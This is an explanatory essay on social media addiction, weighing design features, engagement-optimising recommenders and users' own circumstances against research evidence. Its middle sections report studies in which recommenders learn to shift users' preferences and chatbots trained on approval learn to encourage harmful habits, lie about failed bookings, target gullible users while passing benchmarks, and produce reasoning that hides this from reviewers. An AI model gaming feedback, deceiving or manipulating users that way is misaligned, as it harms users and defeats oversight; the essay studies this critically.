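Likes reward people for posting, and a public count lets them build up approval and lose it. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. Animals act faster when rewards come at a higher rate, because they miss more by waiting. Among 2,039 Instagram users, the gap between posts was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high.

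To test whether likes were the cause, the researchers had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes on a mock social network. Each post drew 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

Lindström and colleagues varied the average number of likes while keeping the spread the same, so their experiment didn't test the effect of unpredictability, though critics sometimes cite it as proof of the slot-machine theory. The experiment also concerned posting, which most people do far less than scrolling, and didn't measure whether anyone wanted to stop. Survey evidence is more relevant to compulsive use. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking* found that a strong desire for social rewards was the best indicator of excessive checking and problematic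 use. This could mean that likes foster compulsion, or that people who get too little approval elsewhere look for it online.

A streak is a count of consecutive days of use. On Snapchat, it counts the days in a row that two friends have sent each other pictures, and missing a day can reset it to zero. Experiments with mugs and other small goods have shown that people often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Sinders and Gad el Rab (2026), in *Exploratory study of Addicting Design*, apply this "endowment effect" to games, where the time a player has spent building a virtual world makes it harder to delete the app. A two-hundred-day streak plausibly works the same way, with the added pressure of letting a friend down by breaking it, but this is an inference from the experiments with small goods.

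### How the features combine

Sinders and Gad el Rab, writing for the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom, list 19 features and principles that can contribute to addiction, and argue that the harm comes from several acting together. For example, a notification might bring a user back to an app late at night. The feed never ends, good posts appear often enough to keep them scrolling, and replies to their own comment give them something to check. Removing any one of these features might make little difference if the others remained.

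The same list includes showing users what they like and making it easy to find friends, which any good social network would do. Sinders and Gad el Rab accept that such features can benefit users, and note that "digital addiction" has no agreed definition. A feature's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence against the company that built it. Mbioh (2025) objects in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* that the whole approach treats users as if they merely respond to stimuli, and plays down the personal and social causes of compulsive use. But the critics' case against companies doesn't require features to work on everyone, because a design that overpowers only tired or lonely people can still do harm on a large scale.

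### The incentive to hold attention

A company could use these mechanisms to foster compulsive use, and critics argue that the way it earns money gives it a reason to. One version of this argument, from Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, runs roughly as follows.

1. A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its app, because it has more chances to show them ads.
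2. Users pay no price, so the company can't charge more for a better product. A feed that leaves people happier without holding them for longer brings in no extra money, at least at first.
3. Rivals are few. People join the network that their friends use, and a large network gathers more data for ranking posts and targeting ads. A newcomer with a more restful feed starts without the friends or the data.
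4. The company therefore judges changes to its product mainly by attention. Cooper and Arnao name time spent and continued use over time as the two key measures for TikTok's recommender.

TikTok is also the obvious objection to the third step, since it broke into a supposedly closed market within a few years. Cooper and Arnao reply that it did so by finding a better way to maximise engagement, which YouTube and Instagram then copied. If they are right, the market may still neglect users' considered wishes, but weak competition is less likely to be the cause. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on online safety, blames the attention business model for "an arms race", which implies that companies are competing. If users choose apps on impulse, more rivals funded by advertising could make matters worse. Competition would help only if people could tell which app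 they would be glad to have used and could move to it without losing contact with their friends.

Advertising strengthens the incentive to hold attention, but removing it would not remove the incentive altogether. Paid streaming services use autoplay even though subscribers pay the same however much they watch. These services have a weaker motive to prolong viewing, since people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. In a resolution published on EUR-Lex, the European Parliament accepts that subscription services may contain addictive features, and that some services succeed without any design to prolong use. *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the campaign group 5Rights found similar features outside feeds, in games and AI apps.

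### How tests can add up to a design

This incentive can shape the product even if nobody at the company wants compulsive use or knows any psychology. Flayelle and colleagues point out that a company with a huge number of users can learn by trial and error, keeping whatever increases use or spending and abandoning the rest.

As an invented example, suppose that a video app runs a thousand A/B tests in a year and launches the hundred changes that lengthen viewing, each by 0.2%. For someone who watches for an hour a day, each change adds about seven seconds, and together they add about 13 minutes. If half of the changes made the videos better and half made it harder to stop, the viewer spends six or seven of those minutes on videos they would rather have skipped. Yet each engineer can truthfully say that their own change added a few seconds and that viewers seemed to like it.

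A company that launches whichever changes increase time spent can end up with a product that looks designed for compulsive use, even though nobody intended that. Similarly, a poultry breeder who keeps the fastest-growing birds can end up with birds that struggle to walk, without ever having chosen weak legs. But the breeder chose to select for growth, and a company's managers choose the rule that decides which changes to launch. The managers may be negligent if they haven't found out that people regret the extra time, or acting with knowledge if they have.

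How much testing makes an app harder to stop using depends on which changes engineers try. Companies keep whatever lengthens use in tests, so a team that mostly tries out better videos will mostly launch better videos. Some tricks, such as switching on autoplay, can also be used only once. To find out how much of an app's growth came from making it harder to stop using, researchers would have to go through its test records and ask users about the extra time they spent.

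### Whether unhappy users leave

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the industry's main reply when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. If people feel they aren't having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" He added that people who don't feel safe in a community eventually join another, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified a week earlier that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being isn't good for the company in the long run.

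Zuckerberg also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, quote his assumption that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". That is usually true, but people also use things more when they find them hard to stop using. When the opposing lawyer asked whether people tend to use something more if it's addictive, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure what to say to that.

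The claim that unhappy users leave is stronger, because leaving is a more considered act than scrolling. But habit can weaken it, because someone who opens the app whenever their phone buzzes isn't deciding each time whether it is worthwhile. Flayelle and colleagues caution that the role of habit learning in problems other than gambling is still unclear, so nobody knows how many users this describes.

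Network effects are a better-established obstacle. Maya might prefer that she and all her friends quit the app together, but she would lose out if she quit alone, because the others would still arrange their evenings there. Cooper and Arnao note that people may stay with a dominant platform even when they prefer a rival's design, and that fear of missing out may keep some of them on it. Their continued use shows only that the app is better than being left out.

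Regret also tends to come late. Maya opens the app in the evening and feels the effects the next morning, when she may blame them on her mattress. People won't leave a product because of a harm they don't connect to it.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company can leave users with no net benefit even if they judge perfectly when to quit. The reply also concerns users in general, while revenue may depend on a few. If a tenth of users spend four hours a day on an app and the rest spend half an hour, the heavy users supply 47% of the viewing time. Some of them will be happily watching chess, but a company could lose a fair number of dissatisfied light users and still earn more by keeping the heavy users on the app for longer.

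The reply is strongest when people notice the harm quickly, know its source and can go elsewhere. Notifications meet these conditions because users can see which app sends them and can silence or delete it. Facebook's year-long test supports this, since extra notifications eventually lowered engagement. The reply probably also applies to spam and threats from strangers. A company that plans beyond the next quarter has good commercial reasons to deal with these problems, but much less reason to worry about a feed that makes its users lose half an hour's sleep a night.

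## The view that optimising engagement is itself the cause

On a third view, a feed optimised for engagement could do harm even if its data recorded only choices that users still agreed with the next morning, and nobody at the company wanted to keep anyone up late. A system can raise engagement by getting better at finding what people like, or by changing people so that they engage more with what it has. Either raises the score, so a program that searches widely enough for ways to raise it may end up changing people, even if no engineer ever thought of doing so.

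In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this a form of cheating because the system changes its task instead of solving it. The engineers have told the system which score to raise, but not which ways of raising it they would accept.

### How changing the user can pay

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, *x*ₜ. Engagement is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which is large when the item's features match the user's tastes. After each choice, the user's state moves to a new value that depends on the old one and on what the system showed. The recommender tries to maximise

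*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is engagement at step *t* and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later engagement counts. With γ at 0, the system is short-sighted and cares only about the next click. With γ near 1, it is patient. Engineers usually train patient systems by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a feed will show Maya two posts, each either a holiday photo or an argument about tipping. She has a 50% chance of engaging with a photo and a 30% chance of engaging with an argument. But seeing one argument raises her chance of engaging with the next to 90%. These numbers are invented.

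| Posts shown | Engagement with first | Engagement with second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, photo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Photo, argument | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Argument, photo | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Argument, argument | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that maximises only immediate clicks shows two photos. One that also counts later clicks chooses the arguments whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5, because they lose 0.2 of a click now but gain 0.4 later. To learn this, the system needs only data in which people who saw arguments early went on to engage more, not a model of Maya's mind.

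A jump from 30% to 90% is implausible, but a long horizon makes even small effects worthwhile. If one argument raised her interest in later ones to just 52%, a system that weighted future and present engagement equally would still achieve higher total engagement from the twelfth post onwards.

Whether this harms Maya depends on which of her preferences count. By her original tastes, two arguments are worth 0.6 and two photos are worth 1.0. By her new tastes, the arguments are worth 1.8. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises such cases and compares eight natural objectives for an AI system. Each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The mathematics can therefore explain why a system would change someone's tastes, but showing that the change was bad requires a separate argument.

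Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a system is exploiting its influence. They imagine training it the same way in a world where posts never affect people's opinions. If it would then recommend something different in some situation, it is engaged in "user tampering". The patient system in the example meets this definition, because it shows Maya the first argument only for its effect on her. A short-sighted system might also change her tastes, but only by accident.

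### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a standard reinforcement-learning program would tamper with users. The program made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earned a point for each click. They added a rule, based on research into polarisation, that showing partisans material from the other side made them more likely to click on their own side's.

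With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and spent the second half getting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they liked, because the rule gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

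A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Polarising users therefore added little reward, yet training repeatedly led to it. A company might be able to avoid tampering while losing little engagement, but only if it looked for the problem, because optimising the score alone does not favour the harmless strategy.

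Carroll and colleagues found a larger difference. Their simulated users made more predictable choices when their tastes lay near certain points, and a recommender could get more engagement from predictable users. A recommender that optimised long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards one of these points and earned 7.49 in engagement, against 5.71 for one that optimised short-term engagement. Scored by users' original preferences, however, the same choices earned −0.08 for the long-term recommender and 1.99 for the short-term one. The short-term recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. Adding a penalty for such shifts greatly improved the long-term recommender's score by the original preferences but reduced engagement somewhat.

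The researchers designed both simulations so that influencing users would increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a set-up in which the system would act on this incentive, and note that real set-ups may differ. The results are good evidence that a system optimising for long-term reward will learn to change users when doing so increases that reward, but they provide no evidence of how easily a feed can change real people. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured this.

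### Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed that can only choose among existing posts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with new conversations until ratings stopped rising.

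| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Apparent success, when the booking tool had failed out of sight | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
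| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem suggested taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding it from colleagues.

Most people who ask for help with gambling would not reward that reply, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Most rated sound advice higher, but the rest were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot could see background notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with the other 98%, because this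 got the highest ratings from both groups.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each type, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When nothing in the opening message or notes distinguished the two types, it had to rely on the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

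A company could easily miss this. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtler ways of discouraging people from booking. When the researchers had a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a reviewer checking it for ill intent would find little.

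Most of these results concern exploiting users' ratings, and only some involve changing the users. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "tampering", which they reserve for deeper and more lasting effects such as changes in values. In the advice setting, which is closest to the example with Maya, the chatbot persuades a hesitant user to do something risky, the user enjoys it, and the ratings for the rest of the conversation go up. The researchers concede that this reward pattern is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training.

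All the users in the experiment were simulated. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, since a few real people plausibly do reward bad advice. But the simulated minority rewarded it reliably and gave recognisable cues, while real ratings are sparser and noisier. The models are also old. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are far weaker than the assistants of late 2026. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what this kind of training rewards than of how a current assistant behaves.

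Training on real users' reactions has produced milder versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. People often give these to affectionate farewells, and the chatbot began overusing phrases such as "bye, sending love!". The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's AI characters also often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They concluded that models predicting these reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

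### Models trained to win an audience

The more general claim about proxies is that a system can raise its score at the expense of something the score leaves out, even if nobody's preferences change. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the majority's choice. Another also taught it to predict the reasons audience members gave. A separate model then checked the results for falsehoods and other problems.

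In El and Zou's most striking result, the audience preferred posts by the trained version of Qwen to posts by the original 57.5% of the time, a 7.5% gain in engagement, while the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. Llama's results went the other way.

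| Share of social media posts with disinformation | Before training | Trained on winning posts | Trained on winning posts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience, so winning people over does not always require more falsehood.

Some of the paper's other headline figures combine results from different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation from Qwen. Llama's rise in disinformation was slightly larger, at 26.2%, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the conclusion.

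A bigger concern is how much the results depend on the audience. With an audience described by biographies, bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and five kinds of behaviour. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, it increased in only 13. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased every time with either audience, but disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour did not always increase.

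El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on human ones, but not that people would still prefer a pitch after buying the product and discovering that the description was false. El and Zou accept that real users may know enough to punish fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

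### Whether real recommenders look far enough ahead

A system can trade a click now for more clicks later only if it takes later clicks into account, and most recommenders mainly predict what a user will do next. X's formula covers only responses to the post in question. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), on a method used at Pinterest, says that typical recommenders focus on immediate measures such as click-through rates. *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move to reinforcement learning "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". Even YouTube's well-known 2019 reinforcement-learning system helped decide only which videos the later ranking stages would consider and did not control the final page, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

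This is a serious objection to the claim that today's feeds work like the simulated programs, which optimise for long-term engagement. A feed that optimises only for immediate engagement can still change people, but only as a side effect, and the changes need not be the ones that bring in the most engagement.

The main reply is that the ranking model is only part of the optimiser. The company's A/B tests also select among versions, and they might favour ones that change users even if every model in the test is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues showed in a simple game that selection can have this effect. In each round, a program could cooperate, which lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the current round's score learned not to cooperate, as expected. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to cooperate as "hidden"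 from these programs, meaning that cooperating would have raised their total score but they behaved as though it would not.

The researchers then trained many such programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still trained on immediate rewards alone. Those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the selection process copied them. This could occur even when selection happened after every round.

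Krueger and colleagues repeated the test with a toy news recommender. Showing simulated readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Selecting the recommenders that best predicted clicks made accuracy rise faster, but it also made readers' interests drift further and the audience narrow more quickly towards a single type of reader. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by driving away people who are hard to predict and by changing those who stay.

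An ordinary A/B test resembles this process in that each version usually keeps the same users throughout, so any change it causes in them counts towards its results. Krueger and colleagues could prevent cooperation in their game by constantly moving programs between environments, so that one program's investment benefited another, but this worked poorly in the news simulation.

But the simulation selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps, while a company compares a few versions that its engineers thought worth trying. A seven-day test also misses any change in users that takes months to increase engagement. Automation may narrow the first difference, and *A/B Agent* (2026) proposes an AI agent that would devise successive strategies for such tests.

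### Recommenders trained to bring people back

Some companies now train for later engagement directly, which makes the objection weaker than it was a few years ago. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to shorten the time between a user's sessions. Kuaishou launched the system fully, and both retention and the number of daily users went up. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that uses predictions of short-term behaviour to choose the set of videos that should do most for long-term satisfaction. So a feed can optimise for long-term outcomes even if each of its predictions covers only short-term behaviour.

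Recommender systems differ in how far ahead they optimise. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) looks ahead only to the end of a session, and its reported long-term gains are estimates from logged data. An audio-streaming system described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) looks much further ahead, predicting how strong a listener's future habit with a show or playlist will be. It rests on the hypothesis that recommendations serve long-term satisfaction by "fostering the formation of specific, recurring engagement patterns". The engineers have explicitly modelled a change in the user and given the system an incentive to bring it about. The habit may be harmless, such as following a weekly podcast the listener loves.

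Companies also use retention to decide which versions to keep. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed, which has more than 400 million daily users. The new version increased time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, that raised the number of users who returned on the seventh day by 0.19%. *HGenPush* (2026) judged a new system for choosing Kuaishou's notifications partly by the number of daily users, which rose by 0.126%. Companies can therefore select versions based on very small effects on whether people come back, at least within a week.

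Optimising for longer-term engagement can also benefit users, as in Facebook's year-long test of notifications. A company that tracks return visits has a reason to avoid the overlong sessions that make people quit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But optimising for the long term also increases the reward for making people dependent on the app, because dependent users keep returning.

None of these tests can show which of the two happened, because better videos and a stronger unwanted habit both bring people back more often. To distinguish the two, a company would have to follow users for months, as with any induced preference change, and check whether those who came back more often were also more likely to say they were trying to cut down.

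## The view that users and their circumstances explain most harm

Even if a company followed its users for months and found that those who came back most often were also trying to cut down, it wouldn't know whether the app was the cause. Some may have been lonely, anxious or out of work before they installed it, and might otherwise have spent the same evenings on a rival app or watching television.

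People who doubt that the systems are the main cause of harm make four independent claims. They argue that users bring existing needs and troubles to the product, that recommenders mostly supply what users already want, that people say "addiction" when they mean something milder, and that some harm comes from everyone else being on the platform. Companies have an obvious interest in such claims, and Meta pointed to a plaintiff's home life in court. But academics with no apparent stake in the companies have produced much of the evidence for these claims, and several of them think the platforms do real harm.

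### Troubles that people bring with them

If unhappy people spend a lot of time on social media, it may be making them unhappy, or they may turn to it because they already are. They may also choose different platforms from happier people. *The mental health and well-being profile of young adults using social media* reports that YouTube was particularly likely to have users with poorer mental health, while daily Instagram users had better overall well-being than daily users of other platforms. Few critics would conclude from this that Instagram is good for people, and the researchers say their results cannot show cause and effect.

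In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University, says that patients rarely come in complaining of an addiction to Instagram. They usually seek help for another problem, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction, and the overuse emerges later. This fits the idea that troubled people are the ones who overuse apps, although people who overuse apps but have no other troubles may never see a psychologist. Rincón also reports very serious cases among children and considers endless scrolling potentially addictive.

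Following the same people over time is a better test of which came first. *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* used three yearly surveys of pupils in Greater Manchester, with 25,629 observations and an average age of about twelve and a half. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, a change in a pupil's social media use did not predict a change in worry, sadness and loneliness a year later, for boys or for girls. Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026) reports a similar result from Sweden, where teenagers' time on social media had no link to depression or anxiety five years later. The Swedish study left out younger teenagers.

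Younger teenagers may be most at risk. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) analysed yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. They estimated that using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, led to about 6 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later. The risk was 1.29 times as high, implying a rise from roughly 22 in 100 to 28. For girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was nearly 11 in 100, though the data are compatible with anything from 3 to 19.

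Vijayakumar and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, sleep and support from parents, so those factors can't easily explain the result, though other differences between heavy and light users might. The Manchester researchers largely avoided this problem by looking at changes in each pupil, but their method could miss harm that comes and goes within a year, or that builds up in pupils whose use stays constant.

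All three studies relied on teenagers' own reports of time spent on social media, which don't distinguish an hour of messaging a cousin from an hour of scrolling. Their results make it unlikely that social media has a large effect on the average teenager's mood over a year or more, but the studies didn't test whether engagement-based ranking causes compulsive use.

### Whether recommenders follow demand

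Estimates based on counting clicks on recommendations are probably too high when they credit recommenders with roughly 10–30% of sites' activity and revenue. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why with the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. A person who needs gloves may well need a hat, and might have searched for one anyway. To measure a recommender's effect, researchers have to know what people would have done without it.

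A team led by Homa Hosseinmardi, a computational social scientist, tested whether YouTube draws viewers towards political extremes. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used bots that started from the viewing histories of real Americans, whereas most earlier audits had used bots without a real person's tastes. The team chose 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

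For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One played the top video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar, and one played a random video from the homepage.

The bots that let YouTube choose watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. It didn't change as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of a steady move towards more extreme content. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage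 after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Their results are good evidence that someone who passively lets YouTube play will not drift to the far right, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence that the recommender only follows demand. The people whose choices the bots copied were seeing YouTube's recommendations when they made those choices, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. A recommender could also offer a viewer 29 moderate videos and one inflammatory one, picked only because that viewer tends to click on such videos. A bot choosing at random would usually miss the inflammatory one.

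The experiment's main limitation as evidence about compulsive use is that every bot watched a fixed number of videos. It could therefore detect a change in what people watch, but not whether recommendations keep them watching for longer.

Other platforms may also behave differently. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that bots' feeds leaned Republican. The researchers modelled what the feeds would have contained if only engagement mattered, to verify that the videos' popularity didn't explain the skew.

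Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite research on Parler, a right-wing social network. When it shut down, its users found conspiratorial content elsewhere, and their overall consumption hardly changed. This supports the claim that much the same harm would occur with a different product. But a platform can help create a demand for such content that continues after the platform closes.

### How much use is compulsive

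The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage is partly responsible for this overestimate. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit".

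They also tested whether the label does harm, using another 824 users. Those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

The 2% figure represents about eight people, and the average age in that survey was 44, so it is weak evidence about teenagers. The main diagnostic manuals contain no diagnosis of social media addiction, so researchers use questionnaires to decide who counts as addicted. Anderson and Wood make a good case against using a clinical word for ordinary heavy use. But they attribute most excessive use to habit, and habits can also be compulsive.

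*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured compulsive use by offering people help to cut down. In 2020, the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their apps, most of which the user couldn't immediately override. In this group, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept these up until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who already used their phones as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set strict limits.

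To measure habit, the economists also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Cutting back on an app now therefore makes it easier to use it less later.

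Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. They estimated that ending self-control problems for good would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, compared with 22 minutes if habit played no part. The reduction is larger with habit because overuse one evening adds to the temptation the next. The larger figure depends on assumptions about how habits build and fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. This assumption is cautious, because if the limits removed only some of these problems, removing all of them would reduce use by more.

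This is the best available estimate of compulsive use, and both sides can draw on it. People would have chosen in advance not to spend almost a third of their time on these apps, but not the rest. The problem also varied widely between people. In a policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the resulting loss at about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what people gain from social media are much higher, from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform.

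The 31% is a share of time and Anderson and Wood's 2% is a share of people, so the two figures don't conflict. The experiment changed people's incentives and gave them limits but didn't change the apps, so it can't show how much of the unwanted time came from weak self-control and how much from app design that keeps people wanting more.

The estimate is also old, as the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread. It included nobody under 18. Participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and adjusting the sample to resemble the country made the estimate larger. Gentzkow has consulted on litigation for clients including Facebook, though the result is not favourable to the company.

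### When everyone else is on the platform

A person with perfect self-control might still use an app they dislike because all their friends are there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested for this among American college students in 2023. Students were asked how much they would have to be paid to leave an app for four weeks, and were told that their answers could determine real payments. The average TikTok user wanted $55 and the average Instagram user $47. From these amounts alone, a conventional analysis would conclude that the apps make users better off.

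The economists then asked what payment students would want if they and all the other participating students at their university had to leave the app together. In that case, the average TikTok user would have *paid* $24 for everyone to leave, and the average Instagram user $6. Setting the value of a world without the app at zero gives the average user's position in each case.

| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
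|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| The student uses it and so do others | −$24 | −$6 |
| Others use it and the student doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

The last row is the row above it minus the amount students wanted for quitting on their own. The average student is better off staying than quitting alone, but would be better off still if the app didn't exist. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. Students most often said they still used it because they feared missing out.

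To test whether students simply liked the idea of everyone putting their phones down, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep. A bigger concern is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined. The true share of unhappy users is therefore probably lower than in the experiment, but still substantial.

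A trap like this can arise without misread data, slot-machine design or a runaway optimiser, but companies can make it worse. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company gains customers by making life unpleasant for people who don't use its product, and give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without iPhones. The trap can also increase compulsive use. Allcott and colleagues note that if one person's late-night posting draws friends back to the app, the friends' habits grow too.

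Other users may also cause some of the political harms that critics attribute to ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated network of 500 users. Each user was a language model playing a character based on a respondent to an American election survey. The characters could post about the news, repost and follow others. They sorted themselves into partisan groups. A tenth of posts received 90% of reposts, and more partisan characters had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.
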